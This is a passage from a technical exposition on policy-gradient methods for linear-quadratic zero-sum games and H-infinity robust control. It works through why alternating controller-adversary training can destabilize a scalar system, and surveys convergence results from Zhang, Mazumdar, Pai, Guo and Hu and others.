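| −5.20 (regulator) | 0.36 | 0.86 | 35.5 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| −5.50 (saddle point) | 0.23 | 0.75 | 34.0 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| −6 | 0 | 0.63 | 37.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | 54.1 | −2.56 | −0.65 |
| −7.5 | −0.68 | 2.43 | none | none | – |

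The undisturbed multiplier is a poor guide to whether a gain is robustly stabilizing. At K = −4.6 the multiplier is 0.63, so the undisturbed state shrinks by more than a third at every step, but the adversary can still raise the cost without limit. The interval of robustly stabilizing gains also depends on the disturbance penalty γ, shrinking towards K = −6 as γ falls to 0.912 and widening towards the whole stabilizing range as γ grows.

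With several state variables, the robustly stabilizing gains need not form a convex set. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three state variables, in which A, B, Q and R_u are identity matrices and the disturbance is multiplied by 0.1. Two gains have norms of 0.435 and 0.701, but the gain halfway between them has a norm of 1.658. At γ = 1, for example, the first two gains are robustly stabilizing but the one halfway between them is not, even though all three stabilize the undisturbed system.

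Zhang and colleagues show that a continuous path of stabilizing gains connects any two robustly stabilizing ones. Bu and colleagues prove that the set of stabilizing pairs is also connected, although it isn't convex in general. A gradient method can follow a curved path, but if the set consisted of separate pieces, a local search that started in the wrong piece could never reach the saddle point without passing through instability.

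### Why the cost does not reveal instability

A finite cost guarantees stability for the ordinary regulator but not in the game. When Q is positive definite, each step of the regulator problem costs at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the state, so the state must decay if the total cost is finite. The game's cost subtracts the disturbance penalty. Under linear policies, the cost of one step is xᵀ(Q + KᵀR_uK − LᵀR_wL)x, and the matrix in parentheses can have negative or zero eigenvalues. The table shows the effect of increasing the adversary's gain from zero while the controller stays at K = −4.6. Its last column gives the value of the formula for C(K, L) from the first section, which holds only for stabilizing pairs.

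| L | Multiplier | Cost of one step ÷ x² | True total ÷ x₀² | Value of the formula ÷ x₀² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 13.9 | 103 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 10.2 | 513 | 513 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 3.5 | +∞ | −21.0 |
| 3.269 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1.155 | −3.2 | −∞ | 9.7 |

At L ≈ 3.269, the state grows by 12 percent per step and exceeds 80,000 times its starting value after a hundred steps. The total cost is still zero, because the controller's cost and the disturbance penalty cancel at every step. Someone who looked only at the total would therefore see a large improvement over L = 0, where it is 36.7x₀².

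The last column shows a second way to be misled. For a stabilizing pair, one can compute the cost without simulation by solving a linear equation known as the Lyapunov equation:

P = Q + KᵀR_uK − LᵀR_wL + (A − BK − CL)ᵀP(A − BK − CL)

This equation usually has a solution for unstable pairs too, but that solution does not equal the cost. At L = 3.5 it gives 9.7, although the true cost is minus infinity. At K = −6.6, the unstable response L = −8.39 from the larger Riccati solution has a computed value of 75.9, compared with 54.1 for the best response. A program that maximized the computed value without checking the spectral radius would choose the unstable response over the best one.

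In the scalar example, exact cancellation occurs only on a curve in the plane of gains. Bu and colleagues identify the general condition for systems with several state variables, where the cost can stay finite if the directions in which the state fails to decay are not observable through the indefinite cost matrix. A learner therefore has to check the spectral radius or watch the state itself.

Even the cost against the adversary's best response, x₀ᵀP_Kx₀, stays bounded as K approaches the edges of the robustly stabilizing interval. It rises only to 48.4x₀² as K approaches −4.95 from inside the interval, and to 64.7x₀² at the other edge. Just beyond either edge, the adversary can make the cost infinite. The regulator's cost, by contrast, rises to infinity as K approaches the edge of the set of stabilizing controllers, and convergence proofs for the regulator rely on this.

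### Is the condition the right one?

One of the four reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 NeurIPS paper objected to the robust stability condition. The reviewer thought it served mainly to make an intermediate term in the analysis easy to handle, and that an assumption on A, B and C would have been more reasonable. The reviewer also wrote that the paper didn't rigorously prove that the condition is necessary.

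The scalar example answers the first objection. A, B, C and the cost weights are the same at K = −4.6 and K = −6.6, yet the adversary has a best response only to K = −6.6. An assumption on the matrices can guarantee that some robustly stabilizing controller exists, which in the example requires γ above 0.912, but it can't determine whether a particular K is one. A stronger assumption couldn't make every stabilizing gain robustly stabilizing either, because for any nonzero C the norm grows without bound as K nears either end of the stabilizing range.

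The exchange after the first round of reviews didn't settle the matter, partly because it shifted to the paper's standing assumption that the game's own Riccati equation has a suitable solution. That assumption concerns the game as a whole, whereas robust stability concerns the controller's current gain. The reply defended the assumption as weaker than a direct assumption on A, B and C and cited a book chapter, but the reviewer checked the chapter and could not find the argument there.

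The second objection is stronger. Zhang and colleagues state that the condition is sufficient for the adversary's problem to be well defined and "also almost necessary", but they cite a lemma in Başar and Bernhard's book for the necessity. The reasoning is short. If the weighted norm exceeds 1, some disturbance of finite energy gives the adversary a positive gain from rest. Multiplying this disturbance by s multiplies the gain by s², so the adversary can make the total arbitrarily large. From any other starting state, the s² term dominates once s is large enough.

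The only remaining case is a norm of exactly 1, which explains the word "almost". At the edge K ≈ −4.95, the cost rises towards 48.4x₀² as L approaches 3.50, where the multiplier reaches 1. The adversary's problem has a finite optimal value, but no stabilizing L attains it. The 2020 definition would allow this gain because it requires only a minimal Riccati solution with R_w − CᵀP_KC positive definite. The 2019 version of the bounded real lemma excludes it by also requiring stability under the best response.

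Three of the four reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance, and the remaining concern in the meta-review was novelty. The reviewer's doubt about necessity is still justified in another sense, because whether the adversary's problem is well defined is a separate question from whether training succeeds. Zhang and colleagues report that updating both players at once sometimes reaches the saddle point from a controller that violates the condition.

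## How alternating training destabilizes the system

Whether alternating training succeeds depends on the starting controller and on how long each player trains before the other moves. Zhang and colleagues show this with two runs on the scalar system, in which training from K = −4.6 and from K = −6.6 ends in instability. They compute every gradient exactly from the system matrices, so sampling noise can't be the cause.

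### Starting from K = −4.6

Because K = −4.6 stabilizes the undisturbed system, it looks like a sensible place to start, together with L = 0. The adversary trains first while K stays fixed, and its natural-gradient update in the scalar game is

L ← L + 2η(0.15Pm − 2.0736L)

Here m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L is the closed-loop multiplier, and P is the cost of the current pair divided by x₀². The first term in parentheses is the adversary's gain from pushing a little harder, and the second is the extra penalty it incurs. L stops rising only if the two terms become equal.

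The difference in parentheses is 3.5 at L = 0, 3.9 at L = 1, 10.2 at L = 2 and 71 at L = 2.4, and it never falls below 3.4 in between. The penalty grows with L, but P grows faster because the state takes longer to decay. L therefore keeps rising until it reaches 2.47, where the multiplier is 1 and the pair is no longer stable.

Zhang and colleagues ran this with a stepsize of 10⁻¹⁰, and the trajectory still went straight towards the unstable region. Reaching it needs about 2.4 billion updates at that stepsize, compared with about fifty at 0.005. Gradient ascent has nothing to converge to because the adversary has no best response to this gain.

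After L crosses the stability boundary, the outcome depends on how the learner obtains its gradients. If a program keeps using the Lyapunov formula, it gets a large negative P just beyond the boundary, which reverses the gradient and pushes L back, so L stays near the boundary. A learner that uses simulated trajectories doesn't get this correction, because the true cost there is infinite. Zhang and colleagues stress that learning cannot continue on a destabilized system because the objective is no longer well defined.

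Unlike the unregulated adversaries that Lee and Lee warn about, this one incurs a penalty for its disturbances. The penalty is large enough for the game to have a saddle point, but it is too small at K = −4.6.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* that the adversary's problem can be ill-posed in finite games too, even though a game that ends after N steps can't add up an infinite cost under any fixed pair of gains. Their condition is the same Riccati condition, applied at each step backwards from the end.

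With K fixed at −4.6 and a final-state cost of x², the adversary in the scalar example chooses a separate gain for each step. Computed backwards from the final state, the worst-case cost matrix takes the values 1, 22.6, 34.0, 43.6, 54.9, 76.2 and 196. The adversary's problem has a solution as long as every value that enters the recursion is below 92.2, because 0.0225 times the value must stay below 2.0736. A six-step game meets this condition because the largest value it uses is 76.2. A seven-step game also uses 196, so the adversary can raise the cost without limit by making its first disturbance large enough.

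### Starting from K = −6.6

Zhang and colleagues start from the gain K = −6.6 and L = 0, with a stepsize of 0.005 and N_K = N_L = 100. This K is robustly stabilizing, so the adversary has a best response, L = −2.5606, and converges to it within its 100 updates. The controller then updates K with L held fixed.

Against this adversary, the controller faces a regulator problem with altered numbers. The disturbance w = 2.5606x changes the dynamics from 2.7 to

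2.7 + 0.15 × (−2.5606) ≈ 2.316

and its penalty changes the state cost from 1 to

1 − 2.0736 × 2.5606² ≈ −12.6

The Riccati equation for the controller's best response is P = −12.6 + 2.316²P / (1 + 0.2025P). Multiplying out gives

0.2025P² − 1.813P + 12.6 = 0

with discriminant 3.29 − 10.20 = −6.92. There is no real solution, so now it is the controller that has no best response. The table follows the controller's gain as it improves against the frozen adversary.

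| K | Multiplier with the adversary | Multiplier without it | Cost of one step ÷ x² | Total cost ÷ x₀² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 31.0 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | 1.13 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −3.6 | −53.7 |
| −2.9 | 1.01 | 1.40 | −4.2 | −∞ |

The total falls until K reaches the edge of stability at about −2.92, and the gradient never vanishes before that. At a stepsize of 0.005, the controller passes the saddle-point gain of −5.50 after about ten of its hundred updates and crosses the edge of stability after about seventy. Zhang and colleagues report that infinitesimal steps lead to the same place if the controller takes enough of them.

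The third column shows that the damage begins well before the pair becomes unstable. Once K rises above −3.78, the controller no longer stabilizes the system on its own and relies on the disturbance to help. The frozen adversary's disturbance was harmful only because K = −6.6 makes the state overshoot zero. With a weaker controller, the state no longer overshoots, and the same disturbance moves it closer to zero. The penalty on the disturbance also subtracts 13.6x² per step from the controller's total. From K ≈ −3.55 upwards, this exceeds the sum of the controller's own penalties, so a larger state lowers its total.

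### What the two runs have in common

In both runs, one player optimizes against an opponent whose policy is fixed, and the resulting problem has no solution. If the adversary could have responded while K rose from −6.6, it would have stopped pushing the state towards zero long before the controller came to depend on that push. At K = −5, its best response is L = 2.39, which pushes the state away from zero.

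Robust stability guarantees that the adversary has a best response to the controller, but not that the controller has a best response to the adversary. In the scalar system with L fixed, the controller has a best response if the cost of one step is positive at both ends of the controller's stable range, because the total cost then rises to plus infinity at both ends and has a minimum in between. This condition is hardest to meet at the weaker end, where the controller's effort K² is smallest. The step cost there is positive only for L between −2.22 and 3.50, so the condition fails at L = −2.56.

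Bu and colleagues had described this possibility a year earlier. They note that the lowest cost against a fixed adversary can be minus infinity when Q − LᵀR_wL is negative definite, and that the players are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium if both act greedily on the same kind of gradient information. However, the controller can still have a best response when the state cost is negative. At L = 1.5, for example, the state cost is −3.7, but the control cost of keeping the system stable against that adversary outweighs it.

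### Which starts lead to the saddle point

With large N_K and N_L, training becomes best-response dynamics. Zhang and colleagues point out that these dynamics do not converge in every game. In the scalar example, they converge from some starting points. The table below begins with the regulator's gain, which a designer could obtain by training without an adversary.

| Round | K at the start | Adversary's response L | Cost ÷ x₀² | Controller's response K | Cost ÷ x₀² |
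|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.203 | 1.499 | 35.50 | −5.656 | 33.10 |
| 2 | −5.656 | 0.612 | 34.30 | −5.413 | 33.81 |
| 3 | −5.413 | 1.033 | 34.07 | −5.538 | 33.92 |
| 4 | −5.538 | 0.810 | 34.00 | −5.474 | 33.96 |

Both gains oscillate around the saddle point (−5.4957, 0.8834), and each round roughly halves their distance from it. The costs approach the value of the game, 33.97, from above after the adversary's turns and from below after the controller's. The pair stays stable throughout, with a multiplier that never exceeds 0.59.

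Repeating the calculation for other starting values of K shows that full alternation reaches the saddle point only from K between about −6.26 and −4.95. This range covers about three quarters of the robustly stabilizing interval and 30 percent of the stabilizing interval. Robustly stabilizing starts below −6.57 fail on the controller's first turn, as K = −6.6 does.

For starting gains K between −6.57 and −6.26, the breakdown comes one turn later. For example, from K = −6.4, the adversary responds with L = −1.13. The controller's best response is K = −4.68, which stabilizes the undisturbed system but is not robustly stabilizing. When the adversary trains again, it has no best response, and L climbs to the edge of stability as it does from K = −4.6. Checking only the starting gain or only the first round would not reveal this failure.

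Stopping each player early avoids only some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues also report cases with a finite N_L greater than 1 where training from a robustly stabilizing initialization does not converge, or where the controller loses robust stability during training. Their single-step schedules mostly work from such initializations, although they have no proof for these schedules.

### A stronger adversary makes alternation less stable

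Near the saddle point, one full round of best responses multiplies a small error in K by

−[B²P / (R_u + B²P)] × [C²P / (R_w − C²P)]

where P belongs to the saddle point. The factors come from differentiating each player's best response with respect to the opponent's gain. In the example they are 0.87 and 0.58, so the error changes sign and shrinks to 51 percent of its size, in line with the table.

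The first factor is always below 1, but the second has no such limit because its denominator shrinks towards zero as γ falls. The product reaches 1 in absolute value at γ ≈ 1.21. For any smaller γ, full alternation moves away from the saddle point even if it starts close by, although the game has a solution down to γ ≈ 0.912.

At γ = 1, the saddle-point gain is −5.85 and each round multiplies the error by about −3.8. If the controller starts at K = −5.80, its error is 0.05. The adversary responds with L = 2.65, and the controller moves to K = −6.04. In the second round, the adversary responds with L = −0.71 and the controller moves to K = −4.92. An adversary at γ = 1 has no best response to this gain, so the problem is ill-posed after two rounds.

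Full alternation can't find the more robust saddle-point controllers, those for γ below 1.21, which is a problem for anyone who uses adversarial training to get a strong guarantee. Training longer in each turn doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that both players optimize perfectly.

### Objections about scope and novelty

The NeurIPS reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper disagreed about the value of analysing linear systems. One noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and asked what would happen in a system that is only locally linear. Another considered the linear-quadratic regulator a good algorithm to analyse but almost never used in practice, and regretted that the analysis assumes the controller sees the full state. A third, who was slightly negative overall, wrote that policy gradient in the linear-quadratic case was already well studied, so the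 technical challenge was unclear.

In their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, the authors suggest applying the method to each local linear model and then combining the controllers. They concede that this would not guarantee global robustness. They also argue that earlier work had settled policy gradient only for the ordinary regulator, not for zero-sum games or robust control.

The objection about scope has less force against the two failures than against a convergence theorem. A single linear system can refute the claim that any stabilizing start makes alternating training safe, whereas a convergence proof for linear systems doesn't establish convergence for other systems. A locally linear system might also have the problem if its state stays near the operating point while the players train.

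One reviewer called the methods and theory somewhat incremental because the setting and much of the approach came from earlier papers. The reviewer considered the demonstration of instability a relevant contribution but found the discussion of the run from K = −6.6 "very vague" and the example not clearly linked to the text before it. Zhang and colleagues replied that the run is a best-response update with large N_K and N_L, and the reviewer raised the score by a point. Two reviewers had concerns about novelty, but the area chair judged that Zhang and colleagues had done enough by pointing out the instabilities and addressing them in the linear-quadratic setting.

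### How common the failures are

A few examples and the share of bad starts in one scalar system don't show how often alternating training fails in larger systems. According to the reply to the reviewers, Zhang and colleagues chose their matrices at random, subject to their assumptions, which makes it less likely that they needed a very unusual system to produce a failure.

They also used another non-convergent case, in which all three of their training schemes reached the equilibrium gain after they repaired the starting controller. This supports the view that the original starting controller prevented convergence in that case. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) offers indirect evidence from outside their work. In its experiments on generic test systems, a RARL agent performed well under the original dynamics but diverged under adversarial disturbances.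 This failure occurred in the finished policy and could have causes other than alternating training.

Full alternation may be less likely to succeed in larger systems. In a system made of several independent copies of the scalar system, with each starting gain drawn uniformly from the stabilizing range, it succeeds only if it succeeds in every copy. A bad starting gain in one copy is enough to destabilize the whole system, even if all the others would have converged. The chance of success is 30 percent with one copy, about 9 percent with two and about 0.2 percent with five. These figures are not estimates for a real system such as a robot, which is not made of independent copies and whose starting gains need not be drawn this way.

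## Why stationary points of the game are saddle points

A gradient method can stop only at a stationary point, which in this game is a pair of gains where both players' gradients are zero. In a general minimax problem, such a point may be useless, because the minimizing player could be at a maximum of its own cost. In the LQ game, under the assumptions that guarantee a solution, the only stationary pair that keeps the system stable is the saddle point. This does not show that gradient methods converge to it.

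### The two gradients

In their 2019 paper on the game, Zhang and colleagues derive the gradients of C(K, L) for any stabilizing pair. Write M = A − BK − CL for the closed loop, and let P be the solution of the Lyapunov equation, so that the cost from x₀ is x₀ᵀPx₀. Then

∇_K C = 2(R_uK − BᵀPM)Σ

∇_L C = −2(R_wL + CᵀPM)Σ

Each expression in parentheses combines the direct effect of a slightly larger gain on cost with its effect on the next state, which P converts into future cost. Changing the gain affects every step of the trajectory, and summing these effects gives the state correlation matrix Σ. In the scalar example, where m is the closed-loop multiplier, the gradients are 2(K + 0.45Pm)Σ and 2(0.15Pm − 2.0736L)Σ.

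The cost is neither convex in K nor concave in L. For example, with the adversary fixed at L = −2.5606, the cost is 12.5x₀² at K = −5 and −53.7x₀² at K = −3. A convex function would be at most the average of these, −20.6x₀², at K = −4, but the cost there is 4.6x₀². With the controller fixed at K = −4.6, the adversary's payoff is 36.7x₀² at L = 0 and 513x₀² at L = 2.4. A concave function would be at least the average, 275x₀², at L = 1.2, but the payoff there is 55.8x₀².

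Zhang and colleagues prove that the game is not convex-concave in general by showing that a player's feasible set can be nonconvex. They take Fazel and colleagues' three-state example of a nonconvex stabilizing set and choose the game's matrices so that one player faces exactly that system when the other's gain is fixed. The construction works for either player. Standard results for convex-concave games therefore don't apply, and the proof that stationary points are saddle points has to use the structure of the game.

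### From zero gradients to the Riccati equation

The lemma of Zhang and colleagues applies when the pair (K, L) is stabilizing, Σ has full rank, the matrix −R_w + CᵀPC is invertible, and P is positive definite. Under these conditions, if both gradients are zero, then (K, L) is the saddle point.

1. Since Σ has full rank, the gradients can vanish only if the expressions in parentheses do. This gives R_uK = BᵀPM and R_wL = −CᵀPM.
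2. M contains K and L, so these are two linear equations for the gains. Solving them, which uses the inverse of −R_w + CᵀPC, gives the formulas for K\* and L\* with P in place of the Riccati solution.
3. Putting the gains back into the Lyapunov equation turns it into P = Q + AᵀPM, which is the game's Riccati equation in another form.
4. Only one positive definite solution of that equation produces a stabilizing pair. P must be this solution, so the gains are K\* and L\*.

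In the scalar example, step 1 gives K = −0.45Pm and L = 0.0723Pm, so every stationary pair lies on the line K = −6.22L. Substituting these into m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L gives m = 2.7/(1 + 0.19165P), and the Lyapunov equation becomes the scalar Riccati equation from before. Its solutions are P = 33.97, which gives the saddle point, and P = −0.154.

### What each premise contributes

The solution P = −0.154 shows why the pair must be stabilizing. It gives K = 0.192 and L = −0.031, with a multiplier of 2.78. Both gradient formulas give zero there, so a program that used them without checking stability could stop at this pair, even though the pair's true cost is infinite.

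The full-rank premise is needed because some gains may otherwise have no effect on the cost. Suppose there are two independent copies of the scalar system, and the second starts every run at rest. The second copy never moves, so its gains don't affect the cost. If the first copy's gains are at the saddle point and the second's are K = −4.6 and L = 0, all gradients are zero even though the adversary has no best response to K = −4.6. The premise rules this out by requiring random starting states that cover every direction.

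If −R_w + CᵀPC is singular, the adversary's equation may no longer determine L. This happens in the scalar example at the threshold γ ≈ 0.912, where the stationary pair has K = −6 and P = 37. Against this controller, every L that keeps the system stable gives the adversary the same payoff, 37x₀².

Positive definiteness adds less than it seems to. Suppose two stabilizing pairs are both stationary, with cost matrices P₁ and P₂ and closed loops M₁ and M₂. Using P = Q + AᵀPM for each, together with the two equations from step 1, one can show that

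P₁ − P₂ = M₂ᵀ(P₁ − P₂)M₁

Substituting the equation into itself n times puts n factors of each closed-loop matrix around the difference P₁ − P₂. Both closed loops are stable, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero and P₁ must equal P₂. If the game has a solution P\* with the properties assumed earlier, any other stationary stabilizing pair has the same P, and P is automatically positive definite. In the scalar case, the equation implies that the multipliers of two different solutions have product 1 (for example, 0.359 × 2.78 ≈ 1), so at most one of them can be stable.

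However, the lemma also needs the assumption about P\*, which it does not list among its premises. Zhang and colleagues introduce it in the last step of the proof, as a standing assumption of the paper. It requires R_w − CᵀP\*C to be positive definite, which is stronger than invertible. At γ = 0.9, below the threshold, the pair K = −6.03 and L = 2.48 meets all four listed premises. Its multiplier is 0.36, P is 37.15, both gradients are zero, and −R_w + C²P is 0.026, which is invertible. But with K held fixed, the adversary's payoff is 37.15x₀² at this L, 37.31x₀² at L = 0 and 38.7x₀² at L = 6. This L minimizes the adversary's own payoff, so the pair is not a saddle point, and a game with this γ has none.

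When training settles, a practitioner should therefore check the sign of R_w − CᵀPC as well as the gradients. This check takes little computation when a model is available.

### Equilibria that gradient play avoids

Players may move away from a stationary point even when it is unique. At γ = 1, the scalar game has one stabilizing stationary pair, but the previous section showed that full alternation moves away from it. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in a wider class of games when all players take small simultaneous gradient steps.

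Their games are general-sum, so each player minimizes its own cost and the costs need not sum to zero. Player i's cost is the sum over time of xᵀQ_ix + u_iᵀR_iu_i, where Q_i and R_i are positive definite. Stationary points are again equilibria, because when the other players' gains are fixed, each player faces an ordinary regulator problem, in which a zero gradient implies an optimal gain.

Whether gradient play reaches such an equilibrium depends on how the gradients change around it, which Mazumdar and colleagues describe with a Jacobian matrix. If some of the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts and the rest have positive real parts, the equilibrium repels the players in some directions and attracts them in others. Players who start at random near it then converge to it with probability 0, however small their steps.

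To see how often this occurs, they generated two-player games with two state variables and one input per player. They drew each entry of A uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept the first player's matrices fixed at B₁ = (1, 1), Q₁ = diag(0.01, 1) and R₁ = 0.01. The second player had B₂ = (b, 1), Q₂ = diag(1, q) and R₂ = r. For each choice of b, q and r they drew 1,000 matrices A, computed an equilibrium from the coupled Riccati equations, and checked the eigenvalues of the Jacobian numerically.

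Between 0 and 25 percent of the games had an equilibrium that gradient play avoids, depending on the parameters. The highest share occurred near r = 0.35 with b = 0 and q = 0.01. The paper states that the share was at least 5 percent for every q and r tested with b = 0, but it also reports finding no such game for b between −0.5 and 0.5 when q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. These statements are hard to reconcile, since that range includes b = 0. The percentages describe one small family of games and do not estimate the share among general-sum games overall.

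Mazumdar and colleagues then ran gradient play in two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium gains and using a stepsize of 0.05. In both games, the gains moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle. Averaging the gains over time, which works in some simpler games, did not recover the equilibrium.

These results don't carry over to the zero-sum game. The adversary's state cost is −Q, which isn't positive definite, so the game falls outside the class the results cover. More importantly, Mazumdar and colleagues note that an equilibrium of a zero-sum game can't have the mixture of eigenvalues their theorem needs.

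The scalar example shows the reason. Let k and l be small errors in K and L at the saddle point for γ = 1.44. One simultaneous natural-gradient step changes them by approximately

−2η(7.88k + 2.29l) and +2η(2.29k − 1.31l)

The number 2.29 appears in both updates because both gradients come from the same function C(K, L). It has opposite signs because one player descends and the other ascends. The two cross terms in the change of k² + l² therefore cancel to first order in η, leaving only the terms with 7.88 and 1.31, both of which reduce the error. In a general-sum game, the cross terms come from different cost functions and need not cancel.

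The coefficient 1.31 is R_w − C²P, so the condition that makes the stationary point a saddle point also makes it attract the players. At γ = 1, the coefficient falls to 0.19 but stays positive. Small simultaneous steps that start near the saddle point therefore approach it, whereas full alternation moves away from it. Neither calculation covers starting points far from the saddle point, which require the global convergence results of the next section.

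### Mixed design without a game argument

One can also train without an adversary. Mixed H₂/H-infinity design has a single player, but it has the same solution as the game when the same output is used for both performance and robustness. Zhang, Hu and Başar used a game-theoretic argument to prove that the stationary points of the mixed design problem are globally optimal.

It is unclear how to extend that argument to two different outputs. Pai and colleagues cover both versions in continuous time with a different argument. They use extended convex lifting to find a hidden convex problem, and so prove that every stationary point is a global minimum.

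The method relies on a change of variables. If a smooth, invertible change of variables makes a function convex, every stationary point of the original function is a global minimum, because this is true of convex functions. In control problems, transforming the gain alone usually doesn't achieve this, so the method adds a second variable. In Pai and colleagues' convention u = Kx, the closed loop is A + BK, and the matrix inequality that certifies a controller contains the product (A + BK)X, where X is an unknown positive definite matrix. This product is not jointly linear in K and X, but substituting Y = KX turns it into AX + BY, which is linear in X and Y. A standard matrix identity makes the remaining terms linear as well. The triples (X, Y, c) that certify a cost of at most c then form a convex set, and the gain is K = YX⁻¹.

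Suppose a gain K has a cost J(K) above the optimal value J\*. Both K and an optimal gain correspond to points in the convex set, possibly on its boundary, so the set contains the whole line segment between them. Along this segment, the certified cost falls at a constant rate from J(K) to J\*. The segment corresponds to a curve of gains that starts at K, and the true cost along the curve is never above the certified cost. The true cost therefore has a negative slope at K in the direction of the curve, so K can't be stationary.

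The curve also shows why a nonconvex set of controllers can cause so little difficulty. In the earlier three-state example, the gain halfway between two robustly stabilizing gains was not robustly stabilizing. The same change of variables also works for the discrete-time norm, and averaging X and Y instead of K gives a path between the two gains on which the norm never exceeds the larger of their two norms.

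To rule out bad stationary points, the proof needs a certificate at exactly J(K), which Pai and colleagues obtain from a non-strict inequality. Earlier convex formulations used the strict version, which certifies only costs slightly above J(K) but is enough to compute the optimal value.

Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a stationary point exists. With one output there is always exactly one, but with two there may be none. They give a scalar system with A = −1 and B = 1 in which the performance cost penalizes only control effort, so the policy that minimizes it is to do nothing, which has an H-infinity norm of exactly 1. If the limit on the norm is 2, this policy is optimal. If the norm must be strictly below 1, the policy is not allowed, and the cost approaches its infimum at the edge of the feasible set without reaching it. Pai and colleagues prove that a stationary point exists once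 the limit is loose enough.

Their experiments also show that a good landscape does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will converge. They tested a fixed-point iteration for the two-output problem on a system with three state variables, whose smallest achievable norm is about 5.24. The landscape theorem applies at all three limits they set on the norm, but the iteration reached the global optimum only with a limit of 18. With a limit of 14 it stayed feasible but cycled, and with a limit of 6 it left the feasible set.

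For small systems with a known model, it is sensible to skip policy search and solve the convex problem directly, since it has the same optimal value. But the extra matrix makes the convex problem large. With a 90 by 90 gain matrix and a loose limit on the norm, solving it took about 150 times as long as the fixed-point iteration in the two-output case.

### Minimizing the H-infinity norm directly

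Mixed design keeps the norm below a chosen level, but one can instead look for the gain K with the smallest norm. Guo and Hu (2022) study this problem in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, using the norm as the cost J(K). The problem is difficult because the norm is not smooth. It is a maximum over frequencies, so its slope can jump where the maximizing frequency changes.

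In the scalar example, the slope jumps from −0.56 to 0.26 as K increases past the optimum, K = −6, where the worst disturbance switches between alternating and constant. The gradient therefore doesn't shrink as K approaches the optimum, and gradient descent with a fixed stepsize keeps stepping across it.

For such functions the Clarke subdifferential replaces the gradient. It contains all limits of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of these limits. A point is Clarke stationary if its subdifferential contains zero. At K = −6 the subdifferential is the interval from −0.56 to 0.26, so this point is Clarke stationary. Guo and Hu prove that every Clarke stationary point of the norm is a global minimum, using the same kind of convex reformulation as above. Their proof also requires the norm to have a well-behaved slope in every direction, because a less regular function may still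 have a downhill direction at a Clarke stationary point.

The algorithm, Goldstein's subgradient method, uses all gradients within a distance δ of the current gain. It finds the shortest vector F among their weighted averages and moves the gain a distance δ in the direction −F. This lowers the norm by at least δ times the length of F. If F is zero, the gain is already near a kink or a minimum at that resolution, and continuing requires a smaller δ.

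The norm is coercive, meaning it grows without bound as K approaches the edge of the stabilizing set or becomes very large. Gains with a norm no larger than the starting one therefore stay at least a fixed distance from the edge. If δ is below that distance, no step can destabilize the system. Guo and Hu let δ shrink like 1/n, where n is the step number, and prove that the norm converges to its global minimum.

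We can try this from K = −4.6, where alternating training fails. The norm there is 1.91, and all gains with a norm of at most 1.91 are at least 0.82 from the edge of stability. If the first step is half that distance and the nth step is 1/n of the first, the method reaches K = −5.99 after sixteen steps. Every gain along the way stabilizes the undisturbed system.

Computing F exactly is often impractical. Guo and Hu therefore extend the guarantee to gradient sampling, which uses gradients at randomly chosen nearby gains, and to a variant that needs only values of the norm. In their simulations, the value-only variant converged on all eight randomly generated systems with three state variables. A version that estimated the norm from data behaved similarly when it had enough samples.

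### What training gains and loses without an adversary

The most important advantage of direct norm minimization is that it can start from any stabilizing controller, whereas the game must start from a robustly stabilizing one for the adversary to have a best response. It also needs no schedule of turns, and it has no opponent whose frozen policy the controller could exploit. The designer doesn't have to guess a feasible γ, because the method finds the smallest one.

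Mixed design shares only some of these advantages. It needs a starting point that already satisfies the norm limit. Because its cost stays finite at the edge of the feasible set, the cost doesn't keep the search inside the set as the norm does.

Training without an adversary still involves a worst-case problem. The norm measures the effect of the worst disturbance, so evaluating it means solving the adversary's problem over all disturbances, not just those generated by linear policies. This is a standard computation when the matrices are known. Without a model, the learner must estimate the norm by experiment, and Guo and Hu leave open how many samples this takes. An explicit adversary gives the controller a smooth cost whose gradient it can estimate from ordinary simulated runs, which helps explain why RARL uses one.

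The norm-minimizing gain of −6 has worse average performance than the saddle point at γ = 1.44. Minimizing the norm also gives the designer no γ for adjusting the tradeoff between average performance and robustness.

Guarantees about speed are also weaker. Guo and Hu bound the number of steps needed to reduce the length of F to ε at a fixed δ, and their bound is proportional to 1/(δε). But a short F doesn't by itself imply that the norm is close to its minimum, and they left bounding the remaining gap as an open problem.

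### Closing the gap, and controllers that see only measurements

Later work has partly answered this question. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (Soleymani and Jaillet, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Watanabe, Liao and Zheng, *Policy Optimization in Robust Control*, proved that the discrete-time problem is weakly convex. A weakly convex function becomes convex when one adds a large enough multiple of the squared distance from a fixed point, which limits how sharply it can bend downwards. The 2025 paper uses this property to derive convergence rates for subgradient methods. It also derives a condition that links the size of the subgradient to the remaining gap in value when the controller sees the full state.

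Soleymani and Jaillet address the gap for output feedback, where the controller sees only some measurements and keeps its own internal state, as an estimator does. The landscape is more complicated here because rescaling or mixing the internal state variables changes the controller's matrices without changing its behaviour, so each controller has infinitely many equivalent descriptions. The set of stabilizing controllers may also split into separate pieces, which can't happen with full state feedback. Tang and Zheng had shown in 2023 that Clarke stationary controllers are still globally optimal if they are nondegenerate, meaning roughly that a certificate of their exact cost has an invertible block linking the system's state to the controller's.

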